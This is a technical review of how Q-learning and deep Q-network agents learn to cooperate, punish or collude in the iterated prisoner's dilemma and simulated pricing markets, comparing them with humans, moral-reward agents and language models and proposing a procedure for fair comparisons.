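Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification in Reinforcement Learning*, show that even without bootstrapping, a learner that uses complete returns can converge reliably to an arbitrarily poor policy. More exploration does not always help. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning, and approximate value iteration* (2025) gives an example with one state and two actions in which raising ε creates a solution that has the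 optimal policy but to which Q-learning cannot converge.

Gopalan and Thoppe's function had two weights for four values, so it could not adjust one value without disturbing others. A DQN for the memory-one prisoner's dilemma usually has hundreds of weights for eight values, which is enough to get all of them right. Failures caused by too few weights should therefore be less of a threat than churn. With longer memories the number of states grows quickly, and these failures may matter more.

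### Deep Q-networks that play each other

Before deep learning, Sandholm and Crites (1996) compared Q-learners that used tables with ones that used recurrent networks in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. All learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat but had difficulty against another learner. Tables did better than networks, and longer memories and longer exploration also helped. Leibo and colleagues (2017) later trained independent DQNs on two grid games in which cooperating takes a sequence of actions instead of a single choice. Larger networks made the agents defect more in a gathering game but cooperate more in a hunting game.

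Since then, most of the evidence on pairs of DQNs has come from studies of pricing. An exception is the set of five self-play runs by Bertrand and colleagues, which reached the win-stay, lose-shift strategy.

*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) describes one of the better-documented experiments. Two sellers, each with its own network and replay buffer, competed for a million rounds in the market Calvano and colleagues used. Banerjee repeated this with 100 random seeds. The program kept the last eight rounds of prices but condensed them into 375 states, which record each seller's price level and the direction and duration of the rival's latest price movement.

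With exploration switched off, the average price was 1.65, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. If both sellers charge 1.65, they earn about 57 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over competition. The firms using tabular Q-learning in the study by Calvano and colleagues settled at about 1.78 and earned roughly 85 per cent of that extra profit.

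The difference cannot be attributed to the network, because almost everything else differed too. Banerjee's sellers had six actions instead of 15, a different memory, and an exploration rate that was still about 2.6 per cent at the end. A cleaner test could replace Banerjee's network with a table of 375 × 6 = 2,250 cells. The table would have the same information, because the network receives only the number of the current state. The network uses about 65,000 weights to represent those 2,250 values.

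Banerjee also tested how a seller responds when its rival's price moves by two steps on the price grid and stays there for five rounds. The seller lowered its price by 0.73 steps after a cut and raised it by 1.27 steps after an increase. That looks more sensible than the behaviour of some tabular learners. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) found that a tabular firm cut its price even when they forced its rival to charge more.

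Banerjee defined all six actions relative to the rival's current price, such as matching it or going one step below it. A seller that always matched would therefore follow every price change without having learned to punish anything. A separate test gives better evidence of punishment. When a seller was forced to cut its price, it lost more in later rounds than it gained immediately.

Mellgren's DQNs show that agents can charge high prices without learning to punish price cuts. They earned 95 per cent of the monopoly profit but had not learned to respond when a rival cut its price, so a rival could have exploited them. The 95 per cent is a share of the whole monopoly profit, and competitive sellers in Banerjee's market already earn about 66 per cent on the same measure. When Mellgren added more prices, random demand or products of different quality, the agents did not learn stable behaviour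 within the training period.

Banerjee reports that Deng and colleagues (2024) compared tabular Q-learning, DQNs and two other deep methods in three kinds of market. The strength and form of the collusion depended on the market as well as the algorithm. I expect that no general claim that networks collude more, or less, would hold up in such a comparison.

### Why tables take a million rounds

A firm using tabular Q-learning in the standard pricing game has 3,375 values to learn and updates one per round. Frick calculates that, with purely random prices, visiting each value 20 times would take 67,500 rounds. At a learning rate of 0.15, 20 updates remove about 96 per cent of a value's starting error if the target stays the same.

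Training takes so much longer because the target keeps changing. While the rival sets prices at random, it never retaliates and there is no high price to maintain, so a firm can learn the value of keeping to a high price only after its rival has begun to act on a strategy. With the representative schedule in the study by Calvano and colleagues, each firm draws more than a tenth of its prices at random until about round 576,000. The share falls below 1 per cent only after 1.15 million rounds.

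The exploration schedule can take up most of the training time even in a tiny game. About 160 random rounds are enough to visit each of eight Q-values 20 times, but Grondin and colleagues measured progress over a million rounds when they trained tabular learners in the prisoner's dilemma, with 20 pairs for each setting. After those million rounds, a pair whose exploration faded quickly had not settled on a single outcome, but it had earned about 17 per cent more in total than a pair that slowly reached full cooperation.

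Networks can shorten training in two ways. A network that receives prices as numbers can apply what it learns about one price to similar ones, whereas a table treats 1.50 and 1.53 as unrelated. A network can also learn from stored rounds through replay, although a table could do this too. Banerjee's sellers trained on 64 stored rounds after each new one, or roughly 64 million examples in a million rounds. Counting only rounds of play therefore makes a DQN look more efficient than a table that learns from each round once.

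Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, found that DQNs learned to collude significantly faster than tabular learners. The collusion disappeared in markets with up to ten firms, although the firms colluded better with a different state description. According to Banerjee, this description used the average, lowest and highest prices of the last round. Grondin and colleagues also found that DQNs converged faster, but their DQNs received the last ten rounds as input and their tabular learners only the last one, so the extra memory may account for part of the difference in speed.

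Little of this speed should carry over to the prisoner's dilemma. With only two actions and four states, there are no similar prices to learn from. The only remaining source of speed is the reuse of old rounds, which can hurt learning when the opponent has since changed its strategy.

### Collusion within 50,000 rounds

Frick's own experiment shows how far newer methods can cut the training time. It used soft actor-critic learners rather than DQNs. In each learner, one network estimates values and another chooses prices from a continuous range, with an incentive to keep some randomness. The learners maximise average profit, without a discount factor. Frick trained 100 pairs, each with separate networks, in the market that Calvano and colleagues used.

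After 50,000 rounds, the pairs earned on average about 30 per cent of the extra profit available to a cartel (range 10 to 60 per cent). They earned much less than firms using tabular Q-learning, but took about a twentieth of the time. At one price change an hour, 50,000 rounds would still take almost six years.

Frick ran two tests on each pair of firms, freezing both networks, forcing one firm to make the most profitable one-round response to its rival's last price, and then letting both follow their learned strategies. In 36 per cent of these tests (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 43 per cent), the deviating firm gained nothing over 100 rounds. According to the paper's abstract, learned punishments made deviations unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations, but the figure is a share of individual tests.

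A pair is in equilibrium only if neither firm gains from deviating. With 72 passes in 200 tests, both firms passed in at most 36 of the 100 pairs, and the number could be much lower. Firms can also pass without colluding. Two firms that already charge competitive prices have almost nothing to gain from a one-round deviation, and 41 per cent of the tests passed after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level. The share fell to 29 per cent at 30,000 rounds before it rose again.

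The price paths provide better support for punishment. In every case that passed at 50,000 rounds, Frick found that the rival cut its price and that prices then gradually rose again. When Frick repeated the deviation for five rounds, 83 per cent of the previously unprofitable deviations remained unprofitable.

In the other 64 per cent of tests, deviating was profitable. About a fifth of the simulations with profitable deviations contained some punishment, but too little to deter the firm. Other firms kept their prices high whatever the rival did. Frick describes the typical gain as hundredths of a per cent, but this is an average over 100 rounds. The mean gain over all tests was 0.06 per cent, equal to about 6 per cent of one round's profit, while the median was only about 0.3 per cent of one round's profit.

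Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another deep method. It earned more than 80 per cent of the extra cartel profit after only about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices unconditionally. It was the fastest method to reach high prices, and it did so without punishment. A short training time does not show whether the learners have reached an equilibrium.

### Separating the network from the second learner

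The evidence falls into four cases, according to whether the learner has a table or a network and whether its opponent is learning too:

| | Opponent's strategy is fixed | Opponent is also learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Table** | Converges to the best reply, given enough exploration and a suitable learning rate | Coupling between memoryless players, switching between strategy pairs, no general proof of convergence |
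| **Network** | Churn; with too few weights, also oscillation or convergence to a poor policy | Any of these, with each player's flips disturbing the other |

The instabilities in the top right cell also occur in tabular Q-learning, so they come from having two learners. With a network, a learned strategy can also change in states that the players have not visited, and it can keep flipping even when the opponent's strategy is fixed. Stale data come from the replay buffer, and tabular Q-learning with a buffer would have them too.

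The two causes probably reinforce each other in the bottom right cell. Schaul and colleagues list shifting data as one source of noise that can contribute to churn, and an opponent whose network churns shifts the data constantly. An experimenter can separate the two causes by freezing one player's strategy partway through a run while the other keeps training. Flips that persist once the buffer contains only rounds played after the freeze come from the network and its training.

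The results for tables carry over to networks only in part. The condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be a best reply to itself is the same for any learner, because it depends on the payoffs, the discount factor and the slip rate. But networks may not reach that strategy the way tabular learners do. Bertrand and colleagues' proof relies on untried actions keeping their optimistic values until the player needs them, and in a network every update can change those values.

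## Comparing learned strategies across kinds of agents

Q-learners of the same kind can end up cooperating or defecting depending on their starting values, exploration schedule or replay buffer. Researchers who claim that one type of agent cooperates more than another therefore have to show that the type caused the difference, and that the ranking would not change if training stopped a little earlier or later. The most thorough comparison so far is between tabular Q-learners and people. Another line of work compares Q-learners that receive different moral rewards.

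### Humans and Q-learners in the same games

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues gave tabular Q-learners a prisoner's dilemma that people had already played in laboratories. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor γ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, which makes twelve treatments. For the human players, γ was the chance that the game would continue for another round.

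Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs in each treatment, with one round of memory and α = 0.15, until neither player's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds. They recruited 240 people for the four treatments with R of at least 40 and γ of at least 0.9, and took the other human data from earlier experiments.

In the baseline, each Q-learner makes about 1,900 random moves before exploration dies out. In a second setting it makes about 96,000. These are the percentages of cooperative choices:

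| R | γ | Humans | Q-learners, baseline | Q-learners, 50 times the exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 36.4 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 51.6 | 37.8 | 7.6 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 59.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 79.7 | 39.1 | 19.5 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 84.7 |
| 48 | 0.50 | 45.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
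| 48 | 0.75 | 68.2 | 31.1 | 27.0 |
| 48 | 0.90 | 88.9 | 66.1 | 81.5 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 87.8 | 60.0 | 91.4 |

At baseline exploration, humans cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve treatments, by as much as 59 points at R = 40 and γ = 0.75. With the extra exploration, the Q-learners cooperated more than humans in two treatments, by 2 and 4 points.

That small lead depends on when cooperation is measured. The Q-learners' figures come from 1,000 rounds after training, while the human figures include people's first, inexperienced games. In the last game of each session, people were ahead in both treatments where Q-learners with one round of memory had led, cooperating 93 per cent of the time against the Q-learners' 84.7 and 91.4 per cent. Q-learners with two rounds of memory and the extra exploration did better. They led by 11 to 14 percentage points in three treatments when all human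 games were counted. Compared with people's last games alone, they were level in one of those treatments and ahead in the other two.

The extra exploration removed most of the cooperation at R = 32 but increased it at R = 48 with patient players. The condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium suggests why. At R = 32, a player who defects once gains 18 and loses only 7 in the next round, so the strategy is not an equilibrium at any discount factor. (Kasberger and colleagues write that it is one at γ = 0.95, which appears to be a mistake.) Grim trigger could support cooperation there, but no baseline pair used it to cooperate. Much of the baseline cooperation at R = 32 therefore seems to result from exploration ending too soon. At R = 48, the gain is 2 and the loss is 23, and cooperation persisted under thorough exploration, as it should if the learners are at an equilibrium.

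### Averages that describe few of the pairs

At R = 40 and γ = 0.9, humans led by 41 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. At γ = 0.95, with the extra exploration, the Q-learners' lead of 2 points was significant at the 0.1 per cent level. Both results come from a test that compares ranks rather than averages.

The ranks are odd because a trained pair tends to cooperate either always or never. In the first case, the standard deviation across the 1,000 pairs was 45 points, close to the maximum of 49 possible with that average. The minority of pairs that always cooperated outranked every human group, of which there were only six. In the second case, most of the pairs probably cooperated in every round and most of the others in none, so the typical pair outranked the typical group even though the averages were nearly equal.

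The average cooperation rate of 60 per cent at R = 48 and γ = 0.95 is misleading in another way. With these parameters, 64 per cent of the Q-learners had learned lose-shift, so much of the cooperation comes from pairs that alternate between CC and DD. The share of lose-shift also explains why cooperation fell from 66 to 60 per cent when γ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, although greater patience should make cooperation easier.

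People cooperated using other strategies. In the four treatments with the highest R and γ, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their longer-memory variants accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of the estimated human strategies. Kasberger and colleagues found no human use of lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift in those treatments. They had to estimate the human strategies from observed choices because people, unlike Q-learners, have no Q-table that can be read directly. The method works well but misclassifies some strategies. When they applied it to Q-learners at R = 32 and γ = 0.9, it classified 80 per cent as always defecting, while the Q-tables showed that 68 per cent did.

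### What the labels conceal

In one part of their analysis, Kasberger and colleagues count every strategy as cooperative except always-defect and a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting, so lose-shift counts as cooperative. At R = 48 and γ = 0.95, about 93 per cent of the learned strategies are cooperative by this definition, but the players cooperate in only 60 per cent of rounds.

Working through the moves of a lose-shift player against various opponents shows how little the label predicts. With R = 48 and no slips, every starting state leads to the same result:

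| Opponent of the lose-shift player | How often the lose-shift player cooperates | Its average payoff | The opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose-shift | 50% | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 33% | 41 | 28.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 29 | 29 |
| Always defect | 50% | 18.5 | 37.5 |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 50 | 12 |

Against an unconditional cooperator, this "cooperative" strategy defects forever.

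The label "grim trigger" has a similar problem. Kasberger and colleagues use it for a player that cooperates only after CC, provided that the pair was in CC when training ended. If the pair ended in another state, they count a player with the same strategy as always defecting, which they say is relatively frequent. Their finding that Q-learners hardly ever learn grim trigger therefore means only that hardly any pairs ended training cooperating under that strategy. With exploration off, a player reclassified this way behaves identically to one that defects after every outcome, but if exploration resumes, only the strategy that cooperates after CC can bring a pair back to steady cooperation.

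The strategies Q-learners learned also depended on how partners were matched. In the main experiment each Q-learner had a single partner throughout, while the people met a new partner after every game. Kasberger and colleagues therefore trained Q-learners in groups of ten and reshuffled the partners after each game. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except at γ = 0.95 with R of 40 or 48. Lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. Repeated restarts can't fully explain the change, because pairs that restarted with the same partner kept lose-shift and win-stay, lose-shift. Training also took longer in the larger groups, and the experiment does not separate the effect of longer training from that of meeting new partners. People still cooperated more than Q-learners under the new matching protocol, but the Q-learners used a different set of strategies.

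### When exploration never stops

In another variant, Kasberger and colleagues never let ε fall below 0.05, at which an agent chooses the non-greedy action 2.5 per cent of the time, and trained the pairs for a billion rounds before measuring cooperation. At R = 48, the pairs cooperated in 16 per cent of rounds at γ = 0.75, 84 per cent at 0.9 and 92 per cent at 0.95. At R = 40, they cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds at γ = 0.9 and 74 per cent at 0.95. In the other seven treatments, they cooperated in 0.4 per cent of rounds or fewer.

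This is close to the setting of Meylahn and Schäfer's stability rule, so it can serve as an independent check of the rule. For ε = 0.05, the rule puts the critical discount factor at about 0.74 for R = 48 and above 1 for the two lower rewards. It correctly predicts whether cooperation exceeds half in ten of the twelve treatments. One of the two errors, at R = 48 and γ = 0.75, is very close to the critical value. The other is more serious, because the rule predicts defection at R = 40 for every discount factor, yet the pairs mostly cooperated at γ = 0.95. That discount factor is higher than any in Meylahn and Schäfer's main simulations, and cooperation measured at one moment is not the same as the share of time spent cooperating. Still, the rule may fail for very patient learners.

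Kasberger and colleagues also use this variant to argue that continued exploration makes lose-shift rarer. But according to their table of settings, exploration in the variant also decayed about 23 times more slowly than in the baseline, so either change could have reduced lose-shift.

### Agents with moral rewards

Moral-reward studies keep the learning algorithm and change the reward. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) compares a selfish Q-learner, whose reward is its own payoff, with five others. A utilitarian agent receives the sum of both payoffs. A "kindness" agent receives 5 for cooperating, and an "equality" agent receives more the closer the two payoffs are. A "mixed" agent combines the kindness and equality rewards. A deontological agent receives a penalty of 5 if it defects against a partner who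 cooperated in the previous round. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) drops the mixed agent, adds four antisocial types, and lets the agents choose their partners.

| | 2023 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Q-table | Deep Q-network, one hidden layer of 256 units |
| Players | Two | 16, eight of them of the same type |
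| What a player sees before acting | Both players' last actions | The partner's last action |
| Payoffs T, R, P, S | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 1, 0 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Non-greedy probability | Falls from 50% to 0 | 2.5% throughout |
| Stored rounds | None | Latest episode only |
| Length of training | 10,000 rounds | 30,000 episodes |
| Runs | 100 | 20 |

In the 2023 study, selfish agents defected against everyone. Utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated, so they did well with each other and selfish agents exploited them in every run. When paired with each other, equality agents ended in mutual defection half the time. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to incomplete learning, because equality agents slowly became fully cooperative in longer runs. The other types had already settled by 10,000 rounds, when the agents were compared.

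Most of the ranking follows from the rewards before any learning takes place. The table gives what a player in the 2023 study gains immediately by cooperating instead of defecting:

| Type | If the other player cooperates | If the other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −1 | −1 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Equality | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The utilitarian, kindness and mixed agents do not face a dilemma, because cooperating is better for them whatever the other player does. The kindness agent's reward depends only on its own action, so its environment never changes and the single-agent convergence theorem applies, given enough exploration and a suitable learning rate. The equality agent has the hardest problem, since its best action depends on what its opponent currently does.

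The deontological agent's cooperation with defectors depends on how the program breaks ties. After the opponent has defected, this agent receives 0 for either action. All its Q-values start at 0 and cooperation always earns 0, so the two values in that state remain exactly equal and neither action is greedy over the other. A program that takes the first action on its list would cooperate every time, and one that breaks ties at random would defect half the time. The result that selfish agents always exploit deontological ones therefore reflects the tie-breaking rule more than the moral theory.

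The selfish agents had little chance to learn cooperation. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, if both agents play win-stay, lose-shift, a single defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers it by 1 in the next round, so the strategy is not an equilibrium at any γ below 1. With the payoffs in the 2024 study, it would be an equilibrium at any γ above 0.5, but those agents see only their partner's last action and so cannot represent it. Neither study therefore shows that selfish Q-learners defect in general.

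In the 2024 study, cooperation reached about 70 per cent in populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority and 60 per cent in those with a deontological majority. The deontological agents learned to cooperate almost always but also to choose defectors as partners, because they could not break their rule against betraying cooperators when playing with defectors. Selfish agents' cooperation rate was highest, at close to 40 per cent, in populations with an equality majority.

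The comparison also depended on when cooperation was measured. In the kindness population, cooperation rose early, dropped to about 60 per cent around episode 9,000 and stabilised only around episode 13,000. An experimenter who stopped at episode 9,000 would have seen no advantage over the deontological population. The curves are averages over 20 runs, and an average can be flat while individual runs keep switching.

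### The scale of the rewards

Agents with different reward functions usually also receive rewards of different sizes, so equal exploration rates do not make them comparable. In the 2024 study, for example, a kindness agent that always cooperates has a long-run value of about 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, while an equality agent that always matches its partner has a value of about 100.

If a tabular learner starts with all values at zero and explores ε-greedily, multiplying every reward by five multiplies every Q-value by five and leaves its choices unchanged. In the running example (T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1, S = 0, γ = 0.8), the gap after CC under win-stay, lose-shift grows from 0.36 to 1.8, and the damage from one slip by the opponent grows from 0.136 to 0.68, which is still 38 per cent of the gap. The 2023 study meets these conditions, so a larger equality reward would not have sped up the equality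 agents.

The equivalence no longer holds if the starting values stay fixed while the rewards change. In the running example, Bertrand and colleagues' route from always defect to cooperation required a starting value between 0.5 and 2.06 for cooperating after DD, so 1.5 works. With rewards five times as large, the range becomes 2.5 to 10.3, and starting at 1.5 leaves the pair defecting forever. The reported ε, α and initial table would be the same in both experiments.

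Reward scale has two more effects in a neural network. First, random initial weights produce outputs of roughly the same size whatever the rewards are, so reward size determines whether the network starts out optimistic. Second, Tennant and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which divides each adjustment by the recent size of the gradients, so the weights move by about the same amount whether the errors are large or small. A network with larger rewards therefore needs more steps to learn its values, but a gap of 1.8 between outputs can survive an accidental shift of 0.5 in one of them that would reverse a gap of 0.36. Under softmax choice, scale also changes how much the agent explores.

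There is some evidence that reward scale did not drive the moral rankings. Tennant and colleagues report that the overall results of the 2024 study did not change when the bonuses and penalties were smaller. This test covers the agents with a fixed bonus or penalty, but not the utilitarian or equality agents, whose rewards are calculated from the payoffs.

### Tables against networks

Sandholm and Crites ran tables and networks in the same game, but more recent contrasts often change the game along with the learner. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, build on an earlier tabular study in which reputations alone did not lead agents to cooperate. They trained DQNs and found that reputations did promote cooperation when an effective social norm governed them. (Under their norm, a player earns a good reputation by cooperating with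 reputable partners and defecting against the others.)

The added games may have changed this outcome as much as the network did. The DQNs played a family of games in which a multiplier determined whether the players' interests conflicted, partly agreed or coincided, and each agent saw the multiplier only with random noise. A tabular learner would need the multiplier rounded to a few levels, and running one on those same levels would show whether the network gave an advantage.

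### Agents that arrive already trained

Language models now play the same dilemmas from a text description of the rules and history, usually with their weights fixed during the game. Such a model has no exploration schedule and no Q-values that change in response to the opponent, so it makes little sense to ask whether it has converged. Its choices can still vary with the wording of the rules, the description of the opponent and the random sampling of its answers.

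*Algorithmic Cooperation* reports such a test from a 2023 version of the paper. The model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, did not adjust its cooperation rate to the discount factor or to the reward for cooperating, whereas humans and Q-learners do. The model is now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that an agent can match another's average cooperation rate in one treatment without responding to incentives.

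*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in several dilemmas with and without a moral framing. Without the framing, GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, had an average morality score of 32.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. The paper attributes such large deviations to the type of game, the opponent, the risk of elimination and, in the framed versions, the moral context. A model's average score therefore depends partly on which games and conditions were tested.

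The number of independent observations also differs. A thousand pairs of Q-learners have a thousand separate training histories, whereas a thousand games with one language model share a single history, so they measure that model's consistency but not what another training run would have produced. People are in between because participants have separate histories but, as Kasberger and colleagues point out, have been learning to cooperate all their lives. A fair opponent for a pre-trained model or a person is a Q-learner that has finished training and is tested with its Q-table frozen.

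*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) studies agents built on pre-trained language models. If developers train such a model further with rewards, the earlier problems with reward scale and stopping time can return. Any comparison of moral rewards in these agents has to account for both, and for the model's initial tendency to cooperate.

### A procedure for comparing types

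These steps would prevent the errors described above. The order matters, because the first two can show that a comparison is not worth running.

1. Work out which strategies are equilibria under each type's own rewards, and check that each type can represent them. This would have shown in advance that the selfish agents of 2023 could not sustain win-stay, lose-shift and that those of 2024 could not express it.

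2. Match the non-greedy probability and the amount of data. The 2024 moral study compares its selfish agents with a "5% chance level" of cooperation, but at ε = 0.05 a pure defector cooperates only 2.5 per cent of the time. Popular agents in that study also play more games per episode, so their updates average over more data. Types with networks need the same buffer and the same number of updates per round.

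3. Tune each type over a grid of equal size, including the starting values and the reward scale, and report the whole grid. In the human comparison at R = 40 and γ = 0.9, Q-learners cooperated 39 per cent of the time at α = 0.15, but only about 16 per cent at α = 0.05 and 20 per cent at α = 0.25. At R = 48 and γ = 0.95, optimistic starting values raised the rate from 60 to 75 per cent. Kasberger and colleagues did vary the settings widely. Averaged over the twelve games, humans led by 20 to 50 points at all 25 combinations of learning rate and exploration, which is much stronger support for their claim than the baseline alone.

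4. Test every trained agent twice, first with learning and exploration off and then with both on. The frozen test shows what the agent has learned, and forced deviations can be part of it. The second test shows whether the strategy lasts. Change only one thing between the two, unlike the variant in which the exploration floor and the speed of decay changed together.

5. Record the greedy action and the action-value gap in every state, along with the state in which training ended. This catches lose-shift under the label "cooperative", grim trigger under the label "always defect", and the deontological agent's tie. The actions in the final round are not enough. If half of the runs end in mutual defection, as with the equality agents, then half of the pairs may always defect, or all of them may be alternating between CC and DD.

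6. Report occupation times and the full distribution over seeds, at several points in training. A mean of 39 per cent with a standard deviation of 45 points describes two groups of pairs, and a reader needs the size of each. For language models, the equivalent is the spread over prompts, framings and separately trained models.

7. Cross-play agents that trained separately, within each type and between types. The human study compares people who play people with programs that play programs, so it does not show what happens when they meet. The pairs in the 2023 moral study did mix types, but each agent had trained against the partner it was tested with. A table of every trained agent against every other would show whether type A's higher cooperation rate carries over to unfamiliar opponents, and whether those opponents can exploit it.
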